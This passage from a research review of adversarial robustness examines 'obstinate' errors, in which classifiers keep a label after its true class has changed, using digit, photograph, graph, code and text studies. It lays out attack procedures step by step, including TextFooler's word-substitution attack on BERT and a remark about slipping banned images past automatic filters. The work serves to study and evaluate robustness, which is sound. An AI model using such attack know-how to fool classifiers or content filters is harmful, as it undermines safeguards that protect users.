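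A budget of 0.3 reduces the problem, but the hand-made attack still changed 26% of labels. If this is typical of MNIST, a perfect classifier could have a certified accuracy of at most 74%, since it would have to change its prediction within the budget for the other 26%. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, reports about 94% at 0.3. A classifier with that score would have to make obstinate errors around at least 20% of digits, so some of the improvement on this benchmark comes from making more of these errors.

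An obstinate error within the budget lowers neither ordinary nor certified accuracy, the usual scores. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that researchers should compare methods across the whole tradeoff between the two. That is a sensible improvement on comparing single results, but they keep the standard definition of certified accuracy, so their comparison misses these errors too.

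### Obstinacy beyond the training budget

One might respond by choosing a budget too small to change any digit. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this would solve the problem by training a series of networks with the same architecture and ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Their resistance to fickle attacks, measured with the original labels, was as follows:

| Training budget | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
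|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.3 | 0% | 6% | 92% | 93% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 90% |

The networks mostly resist fickle attacks only up to their training budget. The network trained at 0.3 scored 92% against fickle attacks at that budget but only 7% at 0.4. Training also made networks more obstinate towards changes larger than the training budget. The network trained at 0.2 gained almost no protection against fickle changes of 0.3 but became more obstinate towards changes of that size. As the training budget rose, the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and even budgets below 0.1 made them more obstinate than an undefended network.

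The same thing happened with the ℓ0 images. The networks tested on these were trained with a limit on the ℓ1 distance, which is the total size of the pixel changes. Raising this limit from 5 to 15 increased robust accuracy against 25-pixel fickle attacks from 41% to 65%, but the networks agreed with people less often on the ℓ0 images.

These curves are the best evidence in the study that robust training causes obstinacy, because the networks differ mainly in their training budget. They also make the result harder to explain, because the copied labels used in training were almost certainly right. A change of 0.1 per pixel adds only faint grey marks to a black background and is very unlikely to turn a 3 into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the result to overly robust features, such as the number of bright pixels. This is plausible, but the curves don't show which features the networks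 used.

The networks might also have learned something like rounding. This can't be the whole explanation, because a network that rounded its inputs at 0.5 would also resist most fickle changes of 0.4, and the network trained at 0.3 doesn't.

### Other images and other rankings

The attack doesn't use the classifier, so it probably underestimates how obstinate each classifier is. An attacker targeting one classifier could draw several versions of a 5 on top of a 3 and keep whichever one the classifier still labels 3. This would lower the undefended network's score too, and these experiments don't show whether the gap between defended and undefended networks would grow or shrink.

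Choosing the images differently can change which classifiers seem closest to people. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started with random noise and adjusted it until two MNIST classifiers confidently detected different digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. Of the nine classifiers tested, ABS predicted the ratings best. When a network with ℓ2 adversarial training disagreed with another network that learns only to map images to labels, people tended to side with the adversarially trained one.

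In Tramèr and colleagues' study, ℓ2 PGD had the lowest agreement on ℓ0 images, at 27%. The two results are compatible because images made from noise and carefully redrawn digits test different things. A network may be less likely than others to detect digits in noise and still classify an image as a 3 after it has been changed into a 5. So it would be too broad to conclude that robust training makes a classifier less like people in general.

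The largest limitation is the use of MNIST, which Jacobsen and colleagues call "typically a poor choice" for studying adversarial examples, partly because its classes are so well separated. Even on MNIST, they found that some pairs of digits were easier to attack than others, so a budget that is safe for one pair may be too large for another. Photographs have more varied pixels and classes, and researchers usually test them with much smaller budgets, such as 8/255, or about 0.03 per pixel, on CIFAR-10. People's judgments of digits at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 don't show whether changes that small ever alter the label of a photograph.

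## Whether perturbation limits preserve the label in natural images

The standard ℓ∞ perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, and a common ℓ2 limit for training on ImageNet is 3. An ℓ2 change of 3, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, alters each colour value by about 2/255. In studies with human viewers, a limit of 8/255 appears to preserve the label of most CIFAR-10 images, but not all. On ImageNet, the clearest label changes found so far need perturbations several times larger than the usual limits.

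### Equal distances, different results

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with two ImageNet photographs, of a goldfinch and a hermit crab. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and replacing the crab with a strawberry changes it by 22. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier should keep the goldfinch label when noise is added and change it when the pineapple replaces the bird, but a robustness test with an ℓ2 budget of 19 requires it to keep the label in both cases.

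The two changes can be the same size because ℓ2 distance doesn't depend on where the image changes. Suppose an attacker repaints a 37 × 37 pixel patch, less than 3% of a 224 × 224 image, and changes every colour value in it by 0.3. The ℓ2 distance is √(37 × 37 × 3) × 0.3, or about 19. Noise of that size spread over the whole image changes each value by about 0.05. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any dataset with small objects, because a small ℓ2 change is enough to cover one up.

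A tight ℓ∞ budget prevents this kind of repainting because it limits the change to every pixel. But Tramèr and colleagues cite three results in which modest ℓ∞ changes affected what an image seems to show. Co and colleagues (2018) made a cat look like a shower-curtain print with a change of 16/255, although random noise of that size means nothing to a viewer. "Shower curtain" is an ImageNet class, but a cat covered in a faint pattern may still be a cat to most people. On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues (2018) reliably misled human labellers with changes of 25/255. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used changes of about 32/255 to gradually turn images of one class into another. Two defences had aimed for robustness at 32/255, so they may have taught classifiers to make obstinate errors.

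All of these changes exceed the usual perturbation limits. But they show that random noise is a poor way to test whether a limit is safe, because random noise would not produce the changes that alter a label.

### Using robust networks to change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) searched systematically for such changes. They attacked ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks to produce altered ImageNet photographs, and 119 people classified the results online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The researchers estimate that random changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 30 don't affect what people see. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

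Their first attack aimed only to change the network's answer from the original category to any other. When they attacked a network trained with a budget of 3 and allowed changes of up to 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Attacks on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. But someone choosing at random among nine categories would miss the original one 89% of the time, so the 90% may only show that the images had become unrecognizable.

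The second attack shows that many of them had not. It changed images to look like a particular new category, such as making a dog look like a fish. People chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by random guessing. Blending in a real photograph of that category, within the same limit on changes, had no effect. The attack worked nearly as well on photographs from the internet and social media, at 55%. Viewing time doesn't seem to explain the results, since those of the first attack barely changed when people saw the images for between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

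A budget of 30 is ten times the usual 3, so these results don't show that the usual budget fails. Gaziv and colleagues also estimated the smallest budget at which people chose the intended category more than 10% of the time, and the estimate for their best network was only 9. But their estimates for two other networks or methods were 47 and 196, outside the range of 0 to 30 they describe searching, so it is hard to know how much to trust the 9.

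The network that produced these images changed its prediction on them too, so they aren't obstinate examples for that network. The robust network was still more easily disturbed than people, who typically needed changes about twice as large before their answers shifted as often. But the images do distort robustness scores, because the standard score counts the network's new prediction as an error even when people agree with it.

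### Attacked CIFAR-10 images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that this already happens at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They trained a classifier with 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks used to measure robust accuracy, fooled the classifier on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled these attacked images, and the three people also labelled the originals.

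On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 gave it to 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They required high confidence in the second case because people who weren't confident were often right anyway, presumably by guessing. By this standard, 727 of the attacked images were invalid.

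For 39% of the invalid images (about 284), most of the people and the classifier chose the same wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues call these *deceptive* and say that many clearly depict that class. The others are *ambiguous*, with no clear object of any class.

If people decide the true label, the classifier was right about the 284 deceptive images, and the 443 ambiguous ones have no right answer. Counting the deceptive images as correct and leaving out the ambiguous ones would raise its score from 73.71% to about 80%. Bartoldson and colleagues instead leave out all 727, which gives 79.49%.

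The count of invalid images is rough, because only three people judged them and all three were members of the team. The judges were also wrong about more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so some of the 727 may have been hard to recognize before they were attacked. The researchers have put some of the images in an online quiz so that others can judge them too.

More importantly, nobody labelled the other 7,371 attacked images, on which the classifier kept the original label. If the true label changed on any of those, the benchmark counted an obstinate error as correct. The study therefore measures how often the standard score wrongly counts a prediction as an error, but not how often it wrongly counts one as correct. AutoAttack searches for changes in the prediction, so it is also poorly suited to finding obstinate errors.

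Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images. If they do, adversarial training at 8/255 would teach a classifier some wrong labels, as it does on MNIST at larger budgets.

### The ceiling on robust accuracy

If some attacked images no longer show the original class, a classifier that labels images as people do can't reach 100% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues put the maximum at about 90%, based on two separate estimates.

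The average human accuracy of 90.46% is based on the assumption that people would be right about all 7,371 images that the classifier got right. The other correct answers are for images that people labelled correctly among the remaining 2,629.

The second comes from a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts how performance improves with more resources. The researchers trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images. For artificial images as good as real ones, one version of their formula is

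*L* = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ + *E*

where *L* is the loss under attack, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only *E* remains. Converted to accuracy, *E* corresponds to a limit of roughly 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

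The researchers treat the match between the two estimates as support for both. The match is suggestive, but the estimates measure different things. The scaling law predicts what would happen if someone attacked an enormous future classifier, while the people judged images made to attack an existing one. An attack on a more robust classifier might have to change the image more thoroughly, which would fool people more often. As the researchers point out, 90.46% isn't how well people would do if someone attacked them directly. An attacker who could search for images that mislead people would presumably lower that figure. But some of the human errors are due to blurry or confusing originals, so the attack didn't cause the whole 10% error.

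The best classifiers are still far below this ceiling. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MeanSparse, an addition to the same network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. The record seems to have stood for two years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same classifier as number one, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the list, none of them published after 2024. (Better classifiers may exist that nobody has submitted.)

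The gap between the record and the human estimate is therefore about 17 percentage points. Leaving out invalid images raises the classifier's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which is still a gap of about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain it. Fickle errors are still the main problem on this benchmark. Of the 2,629 images that fooled the classifier, 1,902 were valid, meaning that at least some of the judges could still recognize the original class.

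That could change as scores rise. If all 284 deceptive images show a new class, a classifier that keeps the original label on any of them is making an obstinate error. A classifier that avoided these errors could reach at most about 97% robust accuracy, and it could exceed about 93% only by giving the original label to some of the images in which people can't see a clear object. RobustBench doesn't distinguish gains made in these ways from real improvements.

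Certified classifiers are even further from this point. The certified training method that reached about 88% on MNIST with a budget of 0.4 has a provable robust accuracy of only 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to RobustBench. Tramèr and colleagues ran their tests on MNIST because robustness on photographs is low.

### Visible changes, natural images and preserved labels

An attacker doesn't have to limit the pixel distance. An *unrestricted* attack might repaint a background wall or change an object's texture, and researchers who propose such attacks usually want people not to notice. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks with 346 participants. Three change colours and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. People noticed the modifications from all six, and GPT-4o, which accepts images as input, consistently flagged the images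 from four.

Fazlija and colleagues screened out colour-blind participants because they would probably miss many of the colour changes. The remaining participants rated how modified each image looked, with real images as a baseline. An attack counts as imperceptible if the average ratings of altered and real images differ by no more than a set tolerance, 0.2 in this study. If real images averaged 1.5, for example, altered ones could average at most 1.7.

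Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires that the change be imperceptible, that people's most common label stay the same, and that the classifier's answer differ from that label. The last two conditions describe a fickle example, with a human panel as the oracle. Keeping the same most common label is a fairly weak requirement. If 95% of people call the original a clock and only 40% call the altered version a clock, the label still counts as preserved when the rest are split among many other answers. Tramèr and colleagues' 70% rule would treat the altered image as having no agreed label.

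Three questions about an altered image are easy to confuse: whether people can see the change, whether the image looks natural, and whether it keeps its label. If people can't tell the altered image from the original when they see them side by side, they will give both the same label. But people in a study like SCOOTER don't have the original to compare with. If someone skilfully replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, the result can look like an ordinary photograph, and a viewer would have no reason to suspect a change even though the label is different. A photograph of a goldfinch with a purple stripe across it looks obviously edited but keeps its label.

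Looking natural is also different from looking unmodified. Fazlija and colleagues note that ImageNet contains many old photographs with low resolution, uneven lighting and other flaws. An altered image with the same flaws blends in with the dataset even if it doesn't look especially realistic. They therefore compare altered images with the dataset they came from instead of with an ideal photograph, so the definition also works for drawings or computer-generated scenes.

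SCOOTER's ratings show that the six attacks don't hide their edits well, but not that the edits changed any labels, since someone can notice that a photograph has strange colours and still recognize everything in it. Whether noticeable editing matters depends on the attacker's aim. Someone trying to get a banned image past an automatic filter may not care if people notice the editing, as long as they can still see what the image shows.

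### Masks that people can see through

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested clearly visible changes by covering photographs with a grid of nested coloured hexagons. They varied the opacity from 0 to 128, on a scale where 255 would hide the photograph completely. Six people sorted 25 images at each opacity into ten very different classes, with no time limit. Several networks classified the full dataset using the same ten classes.

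| Opacity of the mask | 0 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on masked images | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

The mask almost always preserved the label, so most of the ordinary ResNet-50's mistakes were fickle errors. Training on a different mask pattern, at an opacity of 64, removed most of these errors. DINOv2-B, which learned from unlabelled images, did nearly as well without any such training.

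Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people were more robust at every opacity, but in their own figures the specially trained ResNet-50 scored higher than people at opacities of 64 and 96. Even the 6-point difference at 128 is uncertain, because people saw only 25 images, and a single image that everyone got wrong would lower their score by 4 points. The ordinary ResNet-50's drop is much too large to explain this way.

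The number of classes also matters, because people had to tell apart only ten, and the same mask might hide the details that distinguish two breeds of dog. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the mask at an opacity of 128 had an attack success rate of 99.6% against the ordinary ResNet-50, but the human results don't show how many of those images keep their exact label.

With ordinary blending, a mask at half opacity can change a colour value by up to about 128/255, which is 16 times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and people still recognized 93% of the images from the ten classes. In the CIFAR-10 study, Bartoldson and colleagues found images that people put in a different class after changes of at most 8/255. The two studies used different photographs, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it suggests that an ℓ∞ budget large enough to include all harmless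 masks would also allow many changes that alter the label, while a budget of 8/255 excludes most of the masks and still allows a few label changes.

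## Tests on graphs and programs, where the true label can be computed

In the studies of digits and photographs, people could label only some of the altered images. When a formula or program computes the true label, an experimenter can label every altered input, including those that left the prediction unchanged. The experimenter can also check the true label after each step of an attack and find the exact change that flips it. Searching for errors anywhere within the budget, as exact-in-the-ball risk requires, then becomes practical.

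This approach only works if somebody knows the rule that produces the labels. For the two spheres in 500 dimensions, the rule was the distance from the origin, but few real tasks have a rule that simple. Researchers have come closest with artificial graphs, where they can compute every label. For computer code, they have had to rely partly on human labels or on tests written for a different problem.

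### A random graph with a known best answer

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In Cora, a standard dataset, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Predicting each paper's topic is an example of *node classification*. A *graph neural network* does this by combining a node's own features, such as the words in the paper, with those of its neighbours. An attacker adds or removes edges, and the budget usually limits the number of edges changed.

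A person can't look at a paper's citations and see at what point it has moved to another topic. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, therefore generated their own graphs with a *contextual stochastic block model*:

1. Assign each node to one of two classes by a coin flip.
2. Draw the node's features from a normal distribution around its class's mean. The two means are *K* standard deviations apart.
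3. Join each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

Each graph had 1,000 nodes. A node had about four edges on average, roughly three of them to its own class, as in Cora.

Since the experimenters know these probabilities, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the most likely class of a new node from its features, its edges and the classes of the other nodes. Each edge multiplies the odds in favour of the neighbour's class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. Each missing edge also changes the odds, but only slightly. If a node has three neighbours in class A and one in class B, and its features are uninformative, the odds favour A by 4.2², or about 18 to 1. Two new edges to class B make the odds even, and a third makes B more likely. Informative features make the label harder to change. By the same arithmetic, a typical node's features affect the odds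 about as much as a third of an edge when *K* = 1 and about as much as three edges when *K* = 3.

Gosch and colleagues use this most likely class as the true label, which is debatable. Adding edges changes the best guess at a node's class, but not the class that the coin flip gave it, and even for unaltered nodes the best guess is wrong about 8% of the time when *K* = 1. A biology paper is still a biology paper after someone adds false citations to it, so a classifier that keeps its answer is right, as with the blurred number plate. But if someone takes over a social media account and uses it to contact other fraudsters, the new edges are evidence of a real change. Gosch and colleagues mention a case like this, and their definition suits it better.

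### How few edges change the label

They added edges from each test node to nodes of the other class and checked whether the most likely class changed. They prove that, in this model, no other change to the same number of edges works better. The table gives the share of nodes whose label changed.

| Edges added | *K* = 0.1 | *K* = 1 | *K* = 3 | *K* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
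| 2 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as the node already had | 75.7% | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than the node already had | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The labels are stable at *K* = 5 because the features alone are enough to classify 99.3% of nodes correctly. At *K* = 1 the features are enough for only 68.4%, and three new edges change almost half the labels. These budgets are small by the field's standards. An attacker allowed to change 5% of Cora's edges can change 263, and can concentrate those changes on a few papers.

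Some attacks must also preserve the *degree distribution*, meaning how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on. This is supposed to keep the changes unnoticeable, but the true labels can still change. An attacker can take one edge between two class A nodes and another between two class B nodes, and swap their ends to make two edges between A and B, leaving every node with the same number of edges. When Gosch and colleagues tested the restriction on a second kind of random graph, it made almost no difference to how obstinate the networks appeared. In *AHSG*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection. They designed an attack meant to preserve the class, and checked it using the contextual stochastic block model.

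### Over-robust networks

Gosch and colleagues call a network *over-robust* at a node if some allowed change to the node's edges produces an obstinate example. To measure over-robustness, they count how many edge changes a prediction withstands and work out what share of that resistance goes beyond the change of label. For example, if a prediction withstands four new edges but the label survives only three, a quarter of the measured robustness is over-robustness. (The actual score first divides by the node's number of edges and averages over nodes.)

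The results below are for *K* = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's original number of edges. The simplest attack connects the node to nodes of the other class with similar features. Nettack chooses edges that would fool a simpler substitute network, and GR-BCD uses the gradients of the network under attack.

| Classifier | Similar neighbours | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, a common graph network | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
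| GAT, another graph network | 29.2% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Label propagation alone | 13.7% | 5.4% | not tested |
| Network that ignores all edges | 35.6% | 26.4% | not tested |

All six graph networks in the study were over-robust, and against the simplest attack they did only slightly better than a network that ignores edges. How over-robust they were depended heavily on the attack. When the new neighbours look like the node itself, the GCN often keeps its prediction after the true label has changed, which is an obstinate error. When an attacker chooses the neighbours to fool it, the same network tends to change its prediction before the label changes, which is a fickle error.

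*Label propagation* spreads the known classes of labelled nodes along the edges. It helps here because Bayes' rule uses the neighbours' known classes, whereas the graph networks use only the neighbours' features. At *K* = 0.5, those features are weak evidence of class, so a network can't easily identify a new neighbour as belonging to the other class. Some of the over-robustness therefore comes from missing information. At *K* = 1, adding label propagation also raises the GCN's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.6%. At *K* = 3 and above, it lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

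A robustness ranking can reverse if the score ignores changes in the true label. Under an attack that adds random edges to the other class, label propagation is the least robust method by a wide margin on the usual score, but the most robust for *K* up to 0.5 when only label-preserving changes count. The two rankings largely agree under the strongest attacks, so weak attacks are more likely to inflate the scores of obstinate classifiers.

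Gosch and colleagues also strengthen Suggala and colleagues' result that accuracy and robustness are compatible. They add a penalty for obstinate errors to the earlier score and prove that a classifier that minimizes the total still has the lowest possible error rate. The proof assumes that the available classifiers include an optimal one, which may not be true of common graph networks.

No formula gives the true labels of real graphs. On Cora-ML, a related citation dataset, the GCN's predictions for papers with a single edge typically stayed the same after more than ten edges were added, all to papers from one other topic. In the random graphs with *K* up to 3, adding no more edges than the node already had was enough, on average, to change the true label. The GCN is probably over-robust on Cora-ML too, but this comparison can't show by how much.

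These were standard networks without purpose-built defences. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Gosch, Geisler and colleagues trained a network on attacked graphs, limiting only the total number of changes. On a small social network, it learned to ignore the edges almost completely. A limit on the total is very loose for individual nodes. In Cora-ML, for example, 5% of the edges is 798 changes, while most nodes have fewer than three edges. When the researchers also limited the changes at each node to half its edges, the network continued to use the graph.

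On Citeseer, another citation dataset, the accuracy of a network trained with both limits fell from 73.7% to 70.1% when an attacker could change 25% of the edges. An ordinary GCN's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 45.3%. Some of this improvement may still be over-robustness, because the new limit allows two changes to a node with four edges, and two changes altered a quarter of the labels in the random graphs with *K* = 1.

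### Rewritten and repaired code

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six language models trained to flag vulnerable C functions, using two kinds of edits. Rewrites, such as renaming a variable or adding a comment, don't change what the program does, so a detector should keep its answer. Patches are the developers' own repairs, so a detector should change its answer from "vulnerable" to "safe".

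The detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy on unaltered functions, and the 11 rewrites lowered this by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Adding white space made almost no difference, but defining and calling an extra function lowered one detector's accuracy by 18 points. Training on the same rewrite used in the test recovered 69% of the lost accuracy, while training on a different one increased the average loss to 3.2 points. The detectors had apparently learned to handle particular edits, but not to ignore irrelevant edits in general.

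A small drop in accuracy can hide many fickle errors, because a prediction that changes from wrong to right cancels one that changes from right to wrong. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) tested two of the same detectors on functions from the same dataset and found that rewrites changed their predictions in 49% of cases. The two studies used different sets of rewrites, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

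For the patches, Risse and Böhme collected 13,100 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions from two open-source projects. Average accuracies were as follows:

| Training data | Tested on ordinary functions | Tested on vulnerable and patched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary functions | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Vulnerable and patched pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

The 43.4% score is below chance, and obstinacy alone can't explain it, because a detector that gives both versions of a function the same answer is right about exactly one of them and so scores 50%. To score less, it must get both versions wrong more often than it gets both right. One detector scored 29.4%, so it must have called the vulnerable version safe and the patched version vulnerable for at least 41% of pairs.

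Other figures in the paper make this less certain. On average, the detectors reportedly flagged 75% of the vulnerable functions and 65% of the patched ones. That would give an accuracy of about 55%, so it is safer to say that they did little better than chance. They still flagged most of the patched functions, as an obstinate classifier would.

The labels are also less reliable than those of the random graphs. The rewriting rules preserve the program's behaviour, but security researchers assigned the "vulnerable" labels by reading the developers' changes. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of these functions and found a vulnerability in 68, none in 23, and couldn't decide about 9. A detector should give a safe function and its patched version the same answer. But even if all 32 doubtful functions were safe, a perfect detector would score about 84% on the pairs (assuming the patches worked), so label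 errors don't explain the poor results.

Later studies count how often a model gets both the vulnerable and the patched version of a function right. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) lists four possible outcomes, in which the model gets both right, flags both as vulnerable, clears both, or gets both wrong. Random guessing gets both right 25% of the time. Flagging both is an obstinate error if one starts from the vulnerable version, and clearing both is an obstinate error if one starts from the patched version.

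Larger models have also struggled with this test. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), language models rarely judge both versions correctly on PrimeVul, a dataset built to reduce label errors and duplicates. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models and also required them to explain the vulnerability correctly. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on fewer than 30% of pairs.

On PrimeVul pairs, *TREAT* (2025) reports results that vary widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both versions as vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-72B flagged neither in 81.3%. GPT-4.1 got both right in 90.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the other studies or with *TREAT*'s own result for single functions, where the best model had an accuracy of 69.5%. GPT-4.1's result would make more sense if it had seen both versions side by side. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, but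 *PatchCon* (November 2026) still describes the task as challenging.

### Programming problems with altered instructions

Running a program can show whether it solves a programming exercise. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of such exercises, up to ten times in a row each. They deleted words, replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms, or flipped important words, such as "maximum" to "minimum". Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 11,853 programs for the edited problems. Ismailov and Asanova ran these programs on the tests for the original problems, so a program that passes still solves the original problem.

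They also repeated the experiment with the name of the required function masked, because a descriptive name can give away the original task. The table gives the share of programs that passed the original tests.

| Edit | Function name kept | Function name masked |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 85% | 65% |
| Technical terms | 56% | 46% |
| Flipped words | 46% | 34% |

The 85% means that deletion had almost no effect, because the models failed 8–15% of the problems before any editing. It's unclear how much text was deleted. The abstract describes a loss of 90%, but the paper's stated method, deleting 10% of the remaining words at each step, would leave about 35% of the text after ten steps. Passing isn't clearly an error here either, because the deletions don't replace the original task with another one, and someone who sees half a description and an informative function name may reasonably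 guess the rest. Asking for clarification might be better, but the prompt required code.

Flipped words test obstinacy better because they are meant to change the correct answer. Ismailov and Asanova say that 54% of programs reacted, since 46% still passed the original tests. But 8–15% would have failed without any edit. On that basis, the flips account for failures in only 46–50% of the programs that would otherwise have passed. The 54% figure also averages over up to ten successive flips, although the abstract attributes it to a single one. By the tenth flip, the pass rate was below 30% for most models.

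A program that fails the original tests may still not solve the new problem. If the task changes from finding a maximum to finding a minimum, a correct new program and a program that crashes both fail the original tests. Obstinate errors therefore account for at most the 46% of programs that passed, but the other 54% may include many other kinds of errors.

Even some of the passes may be correct. In one problem, the model has to count the segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. The edits replaced "characters" with terms such as "graphemes" and "phonemes". All six models still split the string at the spaces, which Ismailov and Asanova count as a failure to adapt. But calling the characters graphemes doesn't change the number of segments, and it isn't clear what a phoneme in a string would be.

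Masking the function name lowered the pass rate after flips from 46% to 34%. Ismailov and Asanova take this as a sign that models adapt more readily without the name, which is plausible because a name such as "findMaximum" would contradict a request for the minimum. But masking also lowered the pass rate after deletions by 20 points, when there was no new task to adapt to. Some of the extra failures after flips could also come from losing useful information in the name.

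Ismailov and Asanova tested the three models with extended reasoning only with masked names. These models passed the original tests slightly more often than their counterparts, by 4 points with technical terms and by 1.6 points with flipped words, though the second difference was not statistically significant. They may have been more obstinate, or they may have made fewer unrelated mistakes. Determining which would require a reference solution and new tests for each edited problem, much as studies of altered mathematics problems check the new answer. Ismailov and Asanova recommend this for future work.

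## Word substitution attacks on text classifiers

There is no reference solution for checking the true label of an edited film review or pair of questions, so researchers who attack text classifiers usually rely on lists of synonyms, which are supposed to keep the label, and antonyms, which are supposed to change it. This makes both attacks easy to run on thousands of sentences, but errors in the lists make the results less reliable.

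### Replacing words with near-synonyms

A text attacker has to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with, whereas an image attacker can change every pixel slightly. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five possible replacements, the sentence has 6²⁰ − 1 (about 3.7 quadrillion) altered versions, and attacks search only a tiny fraction of them.

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, is a fickle attack that needs only the classifier's scores:

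1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the correct class falls. If a review scores 0.95 for "positive" and 0.60 without the word "great", the importance of "great" is 0.35. When a deletion changes the prediction, the rise in the new class's score counts too. The attack skips very common words such as "the".
2. Take the most important word and look up its 50 nearest neighbours in a *word embedding*, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Keep those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.
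3. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
4. Try each remaining word in the sentence, and discard it if a second network judges the new sentence too different in meaning.
5. If any remaining word changes the prediction, choose the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning and stop. Otherwise, choose the one that most reduces the correct class's score and move on to the next word in the ranking.

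Ordinary embeddings often place antonyms close together, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences. TextFooler uses *counter-fitted* embeddings, which are further adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6% by changing about 14% of the words. On IMDB film reviews, changing 6% of the words reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. Both results depend on the assumption that every altered review keeps its original label.

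### Antonyms and negations

The antonym attack that Chen and colleagues used also ranks words by importance and checks the part of speech. It can replace only one word, using an antonym from WordNet, a lexical database. Their negation attack adds or removes a "not", for example turning "I can do it" into "I can't do it".

They tested these attacks on pairs of sentences, because reversing one word often changes how two sentences relate. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), they attacked only duplicates, since swapping in an antonym is unlikely to make two different questions equivalent. In MNLI, their other main dataset, the classifier decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They left out the neutral pairs because an antonym might not change their label.

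In one MNLI pair, the premise is that employers are still driving and the hypothesis is that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. BERT gave entailment a probability of 99.3%. After the attack replaced "employers" with "employee" in the hypothesis, the probability rose to 99.5%, although the premise doesn't mention employees.

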